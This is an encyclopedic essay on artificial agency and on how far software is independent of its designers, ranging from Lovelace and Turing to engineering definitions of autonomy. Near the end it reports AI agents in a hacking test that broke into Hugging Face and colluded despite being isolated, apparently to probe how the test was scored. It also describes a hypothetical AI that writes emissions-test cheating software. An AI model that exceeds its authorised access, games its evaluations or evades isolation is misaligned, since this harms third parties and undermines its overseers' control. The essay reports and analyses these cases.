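# Software's independence from its designers and the dispute over artificial agency

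## The claim of independence and the three traditions that share it

Artificial agency is the capacity of a designed system to act, in the sense that a person acts and a falling stone does not. Philosophers, computer ethicists and engineers disagree about whether any software has it. Much of the disagreement concerns the designers, here meaning everyone who decides how a system is built or trained, including the programmers, the researchers and the organisation that sets its purpose. If everything a program does traces back to these people, calling it an agent seems to be a figure of speech. Otherwise, one has to say in what respect the program is independent of them and whether that kind of independence is enough for agency.

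The opposing sides agree that some software runs without moment-to-moment direction and does some things that nobody wrote out in advance. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, denies that computers can ever be moral agents, but she wrote in *Computer systems* (2006) that such systems, once deployed, "can behave independently and without human intervention", and that the programmer of a search engine did not have to specify every output for every possible input.

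Accepting this minimal claim commits a writer to little. Johnson accepts it but denies that computers have mental states, while other writers treat it as a first step towards counting software as an agent. The further claims people make depend on what they need the word "agent" for, and three research traditions need it for quite different purposes.

### What each tradition needs the word "agent" for

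Computer ethicists often arrive at the word "agent" by studying accidents. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients within two years and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that the investigators, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, found software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Calling such a machine an agent proposes it as another candidate for blame or censure. Some scholars resist this because it draws attention away from the people who made the machine and put it to use.

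Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, call the resisting group Computers-in-Society, meaning scholars who study computer systems as parts of human social arrangements. They contrast it with a group they call Computational Modelers. The philosopher Elena Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, explains that the analogy between human and machine behaviour is central to the Modelers' programme. According to Popa, Johnson and Miller attribute that programme to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued in 2004 for treating some software as moral agents. She reports that Johnson and Miller themselves defend Computers-in-Society because they hold that computer systems are always "tethered" to human beings. Computers-in-Society is therefore only one of two camps within computer ethics.

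Engineers need a word for machines that work unattended. In computer science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, "autonomy" tends to mean that a robot or program can carry out complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods with no human in the loop. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, a review of how researchers use the term, cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who applied it to robots that carry all their energy and computing power on board. One can test for this: disconnect the robot, leave the room, and see whether it does the job. Blame does not come into it, and neither does the question whether the robot has a mind. (Brooks's robots lack a tether in the literal sense, a cable. The tether that Johnson and Miller have in mind is a connection to people, and a robot can lose the one and keep the other.)

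Artificial life researchers study living systems by trying to make them, or things like them, in software, robots and chemistry. Froese and his colleagues, who work in the field, say it aims to synthesise autonomous agents and, by doing so, to learn what mechanisms produce autonomy in general. These researchers are trying to explain agents, and for them a bacterium is as good an example as a person. They have no agreed definition of autonomy. Froese and his colleagues found that some researchers use the word for a machine's self-sufficiency at a task and others for self-organisation. The biologist Stuart Kauffman ties his "autonomous agent" to a life cycle that does thermodynamic work, and a further group means the process by which a living system makes itself into a distinct thing. Most of these uses share a concern with self-governance, which is also what the word's Greek roots mean.

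The review distinguishes two classes of autonomy. Behavioural autonomy is self-governance judged by how a system interacts with its environment, regardless of who made it. Constitutive autonomy is the self-governance of a system that produces and maintains itself as a distinct entity. Artificial life therefore has an unusual place in the agreement about independence, because a researcher in the field can grant that a robot runs unattended and copes flexibly with its surroundings and still deny that it is autonomous in the constitutive sense.

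These literatures overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests, and Popa's work is useful partly because it draws on all three. She argues that an AI system's goals remain those of the people behind it, using senses of autonomy from Froese and colleagues, an account of machine abilities from engineers, and the social emphasis of Johnson and Miller.

### Four senses of independence

A writer who calls a system independent of its designer may mean any of four things.

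Independence of operation means that the system runs without ongoing human intervention. Johnson gives the example of a landmine that soldiers buried during a war and that explodes many years later under the foot of a child. The mine can only stay as it is or explode, and its designer determined which pressures make it explode, so it has only independence of operation. Johnson grants that it behaves "automatically and independently" but calls it a mistake to think of its behaviour as autonomous, because people contrived and deployed that independence. Robots can be in the same position. Froese and his co-authors point out that engineers' broad use of "autonomous" does not exclude a machine whose behaviour its makers have fixed completely in advance.

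A system has independence of specification when its designer did not write out its particular behaviour in advance. Johnson's second example is a program that searches the Internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm (a piece of self-copying code) in each one it finds, and learns which technique works best on which kind of machine. Its author never specified which technique to use on which machine, and after a while neither the author nor the user can know precisely how the program works. The program does not have independence of goals, however, because its purpose is still the one it was built for, breaking into computers.

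Independence of specification also does not require the system to run alone. Suppose an office uses a language model to draft letters, and a clerk must approve each draft before the model starts the next. The model has this kind of independence because nobody wrote its sentences in advance, even though a person intervenes at every step.

Independence of goals is a stronger kind of independence, in which the system pursues ends that are not simply those its designer gave it. Johnson's program would have it if the program stopped planting worms and began to repair the computers it entered, although nothing in its instructions or its learning method favoured repair. Whether a designed system can do anything like this is disputed. Popa, for example, holds that when artificial systems set their own goals, these are sub-goals that serve ends people chose. But even if Johnson's program changed its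 goals in this way, it would not make itself. It would run on hardware that people manufacture and supply with electricity, and it would count as one program because people had marked it off as one.

A living cell, by contrast, produces both the membrane that separates it from its surroundings and the molecules that carry out this production. This is called constitutive autonomy. In *What is Agency?*, Virenque and Mossio (2023) present the mutual determination of the whole and its parts as the fundamental feature of a natural agent's organisation, one that notably separates living beings from artifacts and machines.

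The four do not form a hierarchy in which constitutive autonomy includes the others. If chemists assembled a cell to break down a pollutant, it would maintain itself as a bacterium does. But on Popa's view its goals would be those of the research programme, since she holds that synthetic organisms ultimately serve human interests, including environmental and medical uses. So a system might have constitutive autonomy but lack independence of goals, and showing that it has one does not establish that it has the other.

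### Why unpredictability is something else

Whether a machine's behavior is unpredictable depends on both the machine and what a particular person knows about it, so unpredictability can change while the machine stays the same. It therefore doesn't show that a machine is independent of its makers, though people sometimes take it as evidence of this. The encyclopedia entry describes risk-assessment software that judges in several American states consulted for parole and sentencing decisions. A 2016 investigation showed that the judges did not fully understand how the software calculated its probabilities, in part because the algorithm was proprietary. Publishing the algorithm would have helped the judges foresee the scores without making the software any more or less dependent on its designers.

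A program can also surprise its designer by doing what it was written to do. The same entry retells a case, discussed by Batya Friedman in 1990, of a programmer who released an early computer worm as an experiment and lost control of it. He had written it to copy itself, but it did so much faster than he had expected. Conversely, anyone who knows noughts and crosses can predict that a program which has thoroughly taught itself the game will never lose, although nobody wrote out its moves.

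Some defenders of machine moral agency put more weight on unpredictability than this. Johnson reports the argument that human freedom involves behaviour that prior causes do not fully determine. Some computer systems are also non-deterministic, with neural networks as the usual example, so the argument concludes that they may be free in something like the human way. Johnson replies that nobody has a way to know whether the two kinds of non-determinism are alike in the respect that matters to morality. Dice are also unpredictable, and no one thinks they are free for that reason. Johnson says that the ignorance of the worm-planting program's designer and user "makes no difference" to their part in what it does, and means that they were engaging in risky behaviour.

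### Agency and moral agency

An agent is something that acts, and the dispute is over what else an agent needs. A moral agent is usually understood as an agent that others can hold morally responsible for what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most analyses of moral responsibility share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and the ability to consider them, and the freedom to choose. A cat that kills a bird meets the causal condition but presumably neither of the others. We say that the cat killed the bird, but we don't hold it morally responsible.

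The word "autonomy" makes the two easy to confuse. In moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on her own authentic thoughts and motivations and can control her behaviour, which bears directly on the condition of freedom. Engineers use the word for machines that work without supervision. A robot lawnmower that finishes the lawn while its owner is out is autonomous in the engineering sense, but this doesn't show whether it is autonomous in the philosophical sense.

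Johnson's case against computers starts from action theory, the branch of philosophy that asks what distinguishes an action from a mere event. She takes from it five conditions:

- the agent has an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and an intending to act;
- an outward, bodily event occurs;
- the internal state causes that event;
- the event has an effect in the world;
- the effect falls on a "patient", someone or something that it can harm or help.

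She argues that computers plausibly meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states, and that this exception disqualifies them as moral agents. They are still not morally neutral, because people build intentions into them, so she calls them "moral entities". Her conclusion concerns moral agency, but the condition that computers fail is a condition on acting at all, so her argument, if it works, also counts against their being agents of any kind.

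Popa does not think such criticism is decisive. She ascribes minimal agency to AI systems but denies them moral agency. Floridi and Sanders instead argue that a moral agent need not be responsible for its actions. As the encyclopedia entry reports their view, a dog that damages property or helps to save a life is the source of a morally charged action. People can hold the dog accountable, in the sense of correcting or punishing it, without holding it responsible. Software can have the same standing, and the people in charge can modify or delete it when it behaves badly. Their disagreement with Johnson is therefore partly about whether the term "moral agent" should require an intending that arises from freedom, as she holds.

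Independence of specification does not settle who is responsible for the results either. In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) consider an artificial agent that can learn and can modify the whole table that governs its behaviour. They argue that even if it met every condition Floridi and Sanders set for moral agency, its designer would retain strong moral responsibility.

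### Three test cases

Three systems, each more complicated than the last, make it easier to see what an account of agency implies.

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep it near the value someone has set. It runs unattended for years, but its maker decided every response in advance. The computer scientist Stan Franklin, whom Froese and colleagues quote, still listed it alongside human beings as an example of an autonomous agent.

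A program that improves at a game such as draughts by playing it starts with the rules and a method for adjusting its play based on its wins and losses. Its designer chose the game, the method and the aim of winning, but did not write out the moves that later win, and may well lose to the program.

In current commercial usage, an AI agent is usually a language model connected to tools such as a file editor. When a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program, the user sets the task and the developer's training shapes how the model approaches it, but neither the user nor the developer specifies which files it will open or which changes it will try.

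## Whether a program does only what its designer told it to do

When an AI agent fixes a bug, nobody tells it which files to open. One might reply that its developer decided this indirectly, because a computer can only carry out its program. People made this argument before electronic computers existed, and it is still a common reason for thinking that software cannot be independent of its designers in any way that matters.

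### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the last of the long notes she added, she warned readers against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

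Those who cite the remark against machine independence usually have an argument like this in mind:

- A machine does only what its designer knew how to order it to do, and did order.
- What a machine does on someone's orders originates with that person.
- Therefore nothing that a machine does originates with the machine.

Lovelace did not write the word "only", and she did not think the designer has to know the results in advance. To show what the engine could do, she set out the operations for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appear in many mathematical formulas. Each number depends on those before it. Twenty-five operation cards, the punched cards that set which arithmetic the engine does, would be enough to compute as much of the sequence as anyone wanted, and none of them contains a Bernoulli number.

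Lovelace added that nobody needs to have solved a problem before giving it to the engine, as long as somebody knows the steps. She mentioned astronomers' calculations of the Moon's motion, which agreed exactly on only about a third of some 295 coefficients. The engine would have eliminated the errors of computation. So she accepted that it could give people answers they did not have, but she thought it could not find a method that nobody had given it. A program can therefore be more or less independent of what its designer specified. The designer may specify the method but not the results, as Lovelace did, or specify neither.

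### Turing on surprise and learning

The mathematician Alan Turing took up Lovelace's remark a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had seen no evidence of machines that could learn or think for themselves, which does not show that nobody can build one. He also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer could originate something, a suitably programmed Analytical Engine could too. Lovelace's objection therefore holds for the Analytical Engine only if no possible program can originate anything.

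One version of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. A critic might say that such surprises come from Turing's own mind and do the machine no credit. Turing replied that finding something surprising takes just as much of a "creative mental act" when the cause is a person or a book. He thought the critic was assuming that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians.

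Turing is right about this, and the lunar coefficients are a good example, since the astronomers had methods and still disagreed about the numbers. But his reply does not answer the objection as it applies to methods. If Turing had calculated more carefully, the machine would have done the same thing without surprising him.

Turing had a different answer to the claim that a machine never does anything really new. Nobody can be certain, he wrote, that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. This challenges the premise that a result belongs to whoever supplied the instructions. If it does, a pupil's work may belong to her teacher, and the teacher's work to an earlier teacher. Anyone who applies the premise to machines but not to people has to explain the difference. One could say that the pupil understands what she is doing and the machine does not, but then the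 argument depends mainly on the machine's lack of understanding rather than on the fact that someone programmed it.

Turing's discussion of learning does more damage. Instead of writing a program that imitates an adult mind, he proposed to write a simple one that imitates a child's and then to educate it, partly through signals of reward and punishment. After a punishment the machine would become less likely to repeat what it had just done, and after a reward more likely. Its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although she might still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment. A teacher who does not know what method her pupil has arrived at cannot have known how to order it. For a machine like this, the premise that it does only what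 its designer knew how to order is false. (Turing mentions in a footnote that the "only" is not Lovelace's.)

In 1950 this was mostly a prediction. Turing had taught one such child-machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

Someone could still defend the objection by saying that the machine learns by fixed rules, and that the designer, by writing them, in a way ordered everything that came of them. Turing accepted that the rules for learning stay the same throughout. The rules that change are lesser ones that hold only for a time, and he compared them to the United States Constitution. The framers of the Constitution "ordered" this year's tax rates in the sense that Congress set them under powers the framers gave it, but that doesn't mean the framers knew the rates or wanted them.

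### A program that learned checkers

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Much of his evidence came from working programs that played checkers (draughts).

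The simplest game-playing program Wiener described scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, each multiplied by a fixed weight. It plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to calculate, from the record of past games, which weights would have best fitted the won games as opposed to the lost or drawn ones. It then plays on with the new weights. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of this the programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them, though they were still clumsy at finishing off a game because most used the same strategy from beginning to end. He admitted that the list of factors might be rigid, but he found originality in the programs' tactics and even in the weighting of their strategy.

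Wiener conceded that people may well be able to understand the elements of any machine's behaviour eventually, but he warned that they may do so too late. A machine works faster than its operators can follow, so they may not know that they should switch it off until the harm is done. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped making bottles. If people cannot intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

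Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes extracts in which he insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out nothing that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. His employer had a commercial interest in this view. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper page from the same year on which IBM experts promise that electronic brains will not take over the world.

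Samuel's program arrived at weights he had not chosen, and he did not need to deny this. Whether the weights had been "put in" depends on what the phrase covers. If it covers everything that follows by fixed rules from the program and its games, then Samuel put the weights in, just as Lovelace put in every Bernoulli number. But then a designer can put something into a machine without knowing it, wanting it or being able to stop it in time, which is enough for Wiener's argument. If the phrase covers only what somebody chose, then the weights are a counterexample to the claim that a machine produces only what was put into it.

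The two men also had different kinds of independence in mind. Samuel denied that machines have goals of their own. Wiener's bottle factory doesn't have any either, since it becomes a disaster for its owner by pursuing the purpose he gave it. Wiener did sometimes go further, as when he compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters, and Samuel's reply directly contradicts him there. But most of Wiener's argument would hold even if Samuel were right that machines have no will of their own.

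Samuel's choice between magic and illusion leaves out compatibilism, which many philosophers hold. Compatibilists think a person can act of her own free will even if prior causes determine everything she does. On their view, showing that a machine is mechanical does not show that it lacks a will, since a person might be mechanical and have one. This is no evidence that the checkers program had a will, but Samuel needed another reason to deny it one, such as the program's lack of desires or of any grasp of what a game is.

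The program was also weaker than the dispute might suggest. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported a much improved version that still could not outplay checkers masters. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the work a milestone but adds that the program fell short of the claims made for it. This weakness matters little to the argument about Lovelace, because even a program that plays only moderately well, with weights nobody chose, shows that a designer need not write the whole method.

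Two decades later Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. He was commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had himself written that the dangers of machines came from human stupidity in material form, not from an independent will. Samuel was judging how much harm computers had done by 1981, which has no bearing on whether their designers understood them.

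### How training differs from programming

Programmers and people who train a system both end up with a file that a computer can run. They reach it by different routes. A programmer who wants to sort letters by postcode writes the steps: read the code, compare it with a list, send the letter to the matching bin. Someone who trains a system to read handwritten postcodes does not know how to write the steps for recognising a badly drawn 7. She proceeds roughly as follows:

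1. She chooses an architecture, a mathematical formula that turns inputs into outputs and contains adjustable numbers, the parameters. In a checkers program like the ones Wiener described, the parameters are the weights. A large language model has billions of them.
2. She collects data. These may be inputs paired with the right outputs, or a setting such as a game in which the system can try things out.
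3. She chooses an objective, a formula that scores the outputs. It usually measures an error to reduce or a reward to increase.
4. A computer gives the parameters starting values, usually random ones, runs the formula on some of the data and calculates the score.
5. An optimisation procedure works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the score and moves each one slightly in the direction that improves it. The computer then repeats the last two steps, often millions of times.

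In the most common method, gradient descent, each round replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Here L is the error, ∇L measures how steeply the error rises as each parameter increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

In a simple case, the formula has one parameter, w, and is "output = w × input". The data is a single example in which the input is 2 and the right output is 6, so the error is (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 16. The slope of the error at that point is −16, so with a step size of 0.1 the procedure raises w by 1.6, to 2.6. The next round raises it to 2.92, and further rounds bring it closer to 3.

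Nobody typed in the 3, but the designer chose a formula, an example and a measure of error that together allowed only that answer, and she could have found it herself by dividing 6 by 2. So the fact that no one wrote down a parameter means little on its own. Large networks are different because no one can work out their parameters by hand, and many different settings usually fit the data about equally well. Which settings the process reaches depends partly on the random starting values and the order of the examples. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he recommended a random element because he expected a very large number of solutions.

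The designer still makes many choices that affect what the system does. She decides what data to include, what counts as success, how large the system is and when training stops. She can also test the result, discard it and start again. The developer of a language model typically trains it first to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, then adjusts it using examples of preferred behaviour and scores for its responses. Developers and users then influence it further by writing instructions and deciding which tools to connect.

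No one writes a trained network's parameter values, the procedures they implement, or most of its outputs. To learn how the network recognises a 7, researchers have to investigate it as they would something they had found. Its independence of specification therefore extends to the method, which Lovelace thought a human had to supply. In their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig even treat autonomy as a matter of relying on experience rather than on the designer's prior knowledge. Whether training can also give a system a goal that differs from the intended one is a separate question.

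One might still describe training as an indirect way of giving orders, with the data and the objective in place of written steps. This description fits the postcode reader reasonably well, because the designer wants it to recognise sevens and chose her examples for that purpose. It is less convincing when a system meets an objective by means its designer would have rejected.

In 2015 American regulators discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests, cut emissions during them and let emissions rise far above the legal limit on the road. In *AI, agency and responsibility* (2018), Johnson and Mario Verdicchio imagine that the company had replaced its engineers with an advanced AI and told it only to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The AI writes the same cheating software. Nobody specified the cheat, and the managers learn only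 that the car has passed. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that the AI causes the fraud but intends nothing, because it is software running on a computer, and that the goal remains the managers'.

Their example sharply separates the goal from the means. The managers supply the goal, "pass the test", and the machine supplies everything else. One can accept this without accepting their reason for saying that the machine intends nothing. That reason applies to every program, whether hand-written or trained, so it would hold even if training made a system as independent in its methods as a human engineer.

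### From unforeseen to independent

A designer's failure to foresee what a system would do is not enough to show that the system is independent of the designer, though people often infer this. Other things are unpredictable without being independent in this sense.

The maker of a fair die cannot foresee how it will land and does not determine the result, so the result is independent of her in a weak sense. But the throw and the table determine the result, not the die, whose own make-up favours no face.

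A program might start with a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. This rule is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point grow into large ones. Here the difference doubles at each step on average, so a programmer who knows the starting number only to within a millionth cannot predict the series beyond about twenty steps. Yet she wrote the entire rule, and running the program again from exactly the same number on the same machine produces exactly the same series.

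Turing had a comparable program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given any sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one. He had set up the program himself, so its unpredictability did not show that it was independent of him.

A trained network is usually unpredictable too, but it has independence of specification because training set the parameters that produce its outputs, and its designer did not write them. Its unpredictability does not add to this independence. The designer could predict an answer by first running a copy with any random choices held fixed, and the network would be just as independent of her.

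The inference therefore also needs the premise that something in the system determined the outcome and that the designer did not put it there. This premise is false for the die, because the throw determined the outcome, and for the chaotic program, because the designer's own rule did. It is partly true for the network. No one wrote the parameters that determine its output, but they came from data and an objective that the designer chose.

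Even with this premise, the argument establishes only independence of specification. A network can lack independence of goals no matter how surprising its behavior is.

Johnson would reject the added premise. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines* presents her as holding that the actions available to an artificial system remain a direct function of its designers' intentions, even when nobody stipulates each action. This seems too strong as a claim about everything the system does. An ordinary programming error produces behaviour that follows from what the programmer wrote but goes against what she intended. Training widens this gap, because the designer's choices about data and objectives can have effects that she neither intends nor recognises. Johnson's claim is more plausible as a claim about the system's function, since people build and use the system for an intended purpose. But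 a system can have a function that people gave it and still do many things that do not follow from their intentions.

Foresight does matter to blame, which may be why people confuse the two questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there is a growing "responsibility gap": the less people can directly control what a computer does or intervene in it, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Whether or not he is right, his argument is about what people can fairly be held responsible for. A company might be blameless for a failure it could not have foreseen in a wholly hand-written program, and culpable for one it should have foreseen in a trained network.

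### How long current systems can work unattended

Independence of operation is easier to measure. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, gives them tasks and compares the results with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By its estimates, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR issued a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

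A horizon of 320 minutes means that the model fails about half the tasks that would take a person 320 minutes, so someone who needs reliable work would have to give it shorter ones. The figure doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. But it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the 16-hour figure is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate.

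In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People supervise the work that Claude leads, so the figure does not measure unsupervised work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the result would be more convincing if outsiders had repeated it.

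Neither measurement concerns goals. METR's testers set the tasks, and a system that completed a month's work alone would still be doing work that someone had assigned to it.

A system can pursue such a task in a way that nobody wanted. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had neither specified the attack nor wanted it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) both examined the incident. METR found that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated and worked together, and that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored.

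If METR's reading is correct, Samuel could have called the break-in a subsidiary intention that grew out of a test people had set up. This would not have reassured Wiener, because OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until about a week after the attack ended.

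## Engineering definitions: working unattended and learning from experience

METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks a system can finish on its own. Engineers were already defining autonomy in similar terms in the early 1990s, mostly with small mobile robots in mind. Some of their definitions require only that nobody is steering the machine, while others require it to pursue goals or learn for itself. Few address how much of the machine's behaviour comes from its designer.

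### From running unattended to having an agenda

The loosest usage of "autonomous" requires hardly any independence. Froese and colleagues found that engineers sometimes equate the study of "autonomous systems" with building robots, and that one can stretch Franklin's "autonomous agent" to cover even a remotely controlled Mars explorer.

Brooks's requirement that a robot carry its own energy and computing power rules out a cable to a wall socket or to a computer across the room, but not a person who gives the robot orders. Rolf Pfeifer, another roboticist, rules out dependence on that person too. His first design principle for autonomous agents is that they must be able to function without human intervention, supervision or instruction, so a robot lawnmower that can work alone is still autonomous when its owner watches from the window. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments*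 similarly defines an autonomous agent as one that acts without human intervention, and calls an agent semi-autonomous if a person in the loop may supply perceptual information and carry out the task.

These definitions all describe independence of operation. Froese and his co-authors object that many artificial agents and all organisms meet such requirements almost trivially. Both a thermostat and a buried landmine meet them.

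Other definitions add goals. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) quotes the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who describes autonomous agents as computational systems that sense and act autonomously in a complex, changing environment, and so achieve the goals or tasks "for which they are designed". Randall Beer, who works on simulated and robotic creatures, requires an agent to be an embodied system that satisfies goals by its own actions during long-term interaction with its environment. The landmine fails Beer's test because it does nothing for years and then acts once. But a delivery robot that receives every destination from a dispatcher passes, because Beer allows the goals to be external. He acknowledged that this class is broad and includes at least all animals and autonomous robots.

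In 1995 the software agent researchers Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings added the requirement that an agent operate without direct intervention from people or other systems and have some kind of control over its own actions and internal state. A program that calculates sales tax may run all night with nobody present, but it runs whenever another program calls it. By contrast, a program that manages bookings for an operating theatre might reject a request because the surgeon is busy. Other programs can send it requests, but its own procedures determine whether it acts on them, even though the designer may have written those procedures line by line. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reproduces Wooldridge's 1999 definition, in which agents act autonomously to meet "their design objectives".

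Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's definition sounds the most demanding. They say an autonomous agent belongs to an environment that it senses and changes. It acts over time to serve "its own agenda", and its actions influence what it will sense later. The last condition excludes a program that adds up a shop's takings, because its totals have no effect on tomorrow's figures. A thermostat meets the condition, because turning on the heating changes the temperature it will measure next.

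Even the strongest wording in these definitions, "its own agenda", leaves open whose goals the system is pursuing. Froese and his colleagues advise reading such talk as loose metaphor, and they quote Franklin's remark that any such agent, human or thermostat, has one overriding concern, which is what to do next. If that is enough for an agenda, anything whose mechanism selects its next action has one. Another definition, quoted by Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, describes agents as software "dedicated to a specific purpose" and then credits them with their own agendas. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who breed robot controllers by simulated evolution, come closer to describing independent goals when they expect autonomous systems to survive by "devising their own goals".

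### Relying on the designer's knowledge

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig hold that the designer's contribution to a machine's behaviour reduces the machine's autonomy. *Intelligent Agents* (1995), a chapter of their textbook, defines an agent very broadly, as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They mean this as a tool for analysis, not a way to divide the world into agents and other things. (Floridi and Sanders also make agency depend on how one describes a system.) An agent's action at any moment can depend on the knowledge its makers built into it and on everything it has perceived so far, which Russell and Norvig call its percept sequence.

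Autonomy matters because an agent's success might depend entirely on built-in knowledge. Suppose a clockmaker somehow knows that a customer will fly from California to Australia on a certain date, and builds the clock to move its hands by six hours at the right moment. The clock then shows the correct time in Australia, but Russell and Norvig comment that the intelligence seems to belong to its designer. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* states the general point that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on "the prior knowledge of its designer rather than on its own percepts".

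In a footnote to the 1995 edition, they acknowledge that "autonomous" has also come to mean something like not being under a human's immediate control, as in "autonomous land vehicle", and say they are using the word in a stronger sense. The clock can run for years without anyone touching it and still have no autonomy in their sense.

Their other examples are insects. A female sphex wasp digs a burrow, stings a caterpillar and drags it back to the entrance. She goes in to check the burrow, comes out, drags the caterpillar inside and lays her eggs. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is checking, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. The entomologist can repeat this dozens of times, and she never changes the routine.

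The wasp senses that the caterpillar has moved and finds it, but her experience doesn't change her plan, in which she always checks the burrow after dragging the caterpillar to the entrance. The plan works only if the caterpillar stays where she left it, which it usually does unless an experimenter moves it. A wasp that was autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense would learn from the failures and, after a few rounds, pull the caterpillar straight in. An engineer building a robot wasp could get the same result with a rule that says to skip the check after three interruptions. The robot would then succeed in the same way as the clock, because the engineer foresaw the problem, without having learned anything itself.

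Real wasps have no designer, but Russell and Norvig compare the reflexes that evolution gives animals to the initial knowledge an engineer gives a machine. On this view, the wasp's reliance on knowledge she had before any experience limits her autonomy, whatever the source of that knowledge.

They suggest building in some of this knowledge along with an ability to learn, because an agent with neither experience nor help from its designer would have to act at random. A robot vacuum cleaner might start with a standard route and learn where dirt tends to appear. After enough experience, they say, a rational agent's behaviour can become "effectively independent" of what it started with. They want this for largely practical reasons, since a machine that runs on built-in assumptions works only where those assumptions hold.

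Their treatment of lookup tables has the odd consequence that two agents can behave identically even though only one is autonomous. They consider a chess program that stores a move for every possible percept sequence. The table would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, so nobody could build it, but they add that such a program would have no autonomy at all because the choice of actions is entirely built in. Yet the program consults everything it has perceived before each move. They also point out that a table of this kind can describe any agent, including agents that learn. If one vacuum cleaner learned where the dirt is, and another followed a table listing exactly what the first would do after every possible history, only the first would be autonomous, although both would behave the same way in every room.

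On this definition, autonomy depends on both a machine's behaviour and the source of the knowledge behind it. The definition therefore bears directly on independence from designers, but it also means that watching a machine can't conclusively show how autonomous it is. This is a small problem in practice, because no designer could fill in the table. If a machine copes with many conditions that its designer did not foresee, that is good evidence that it has learned.

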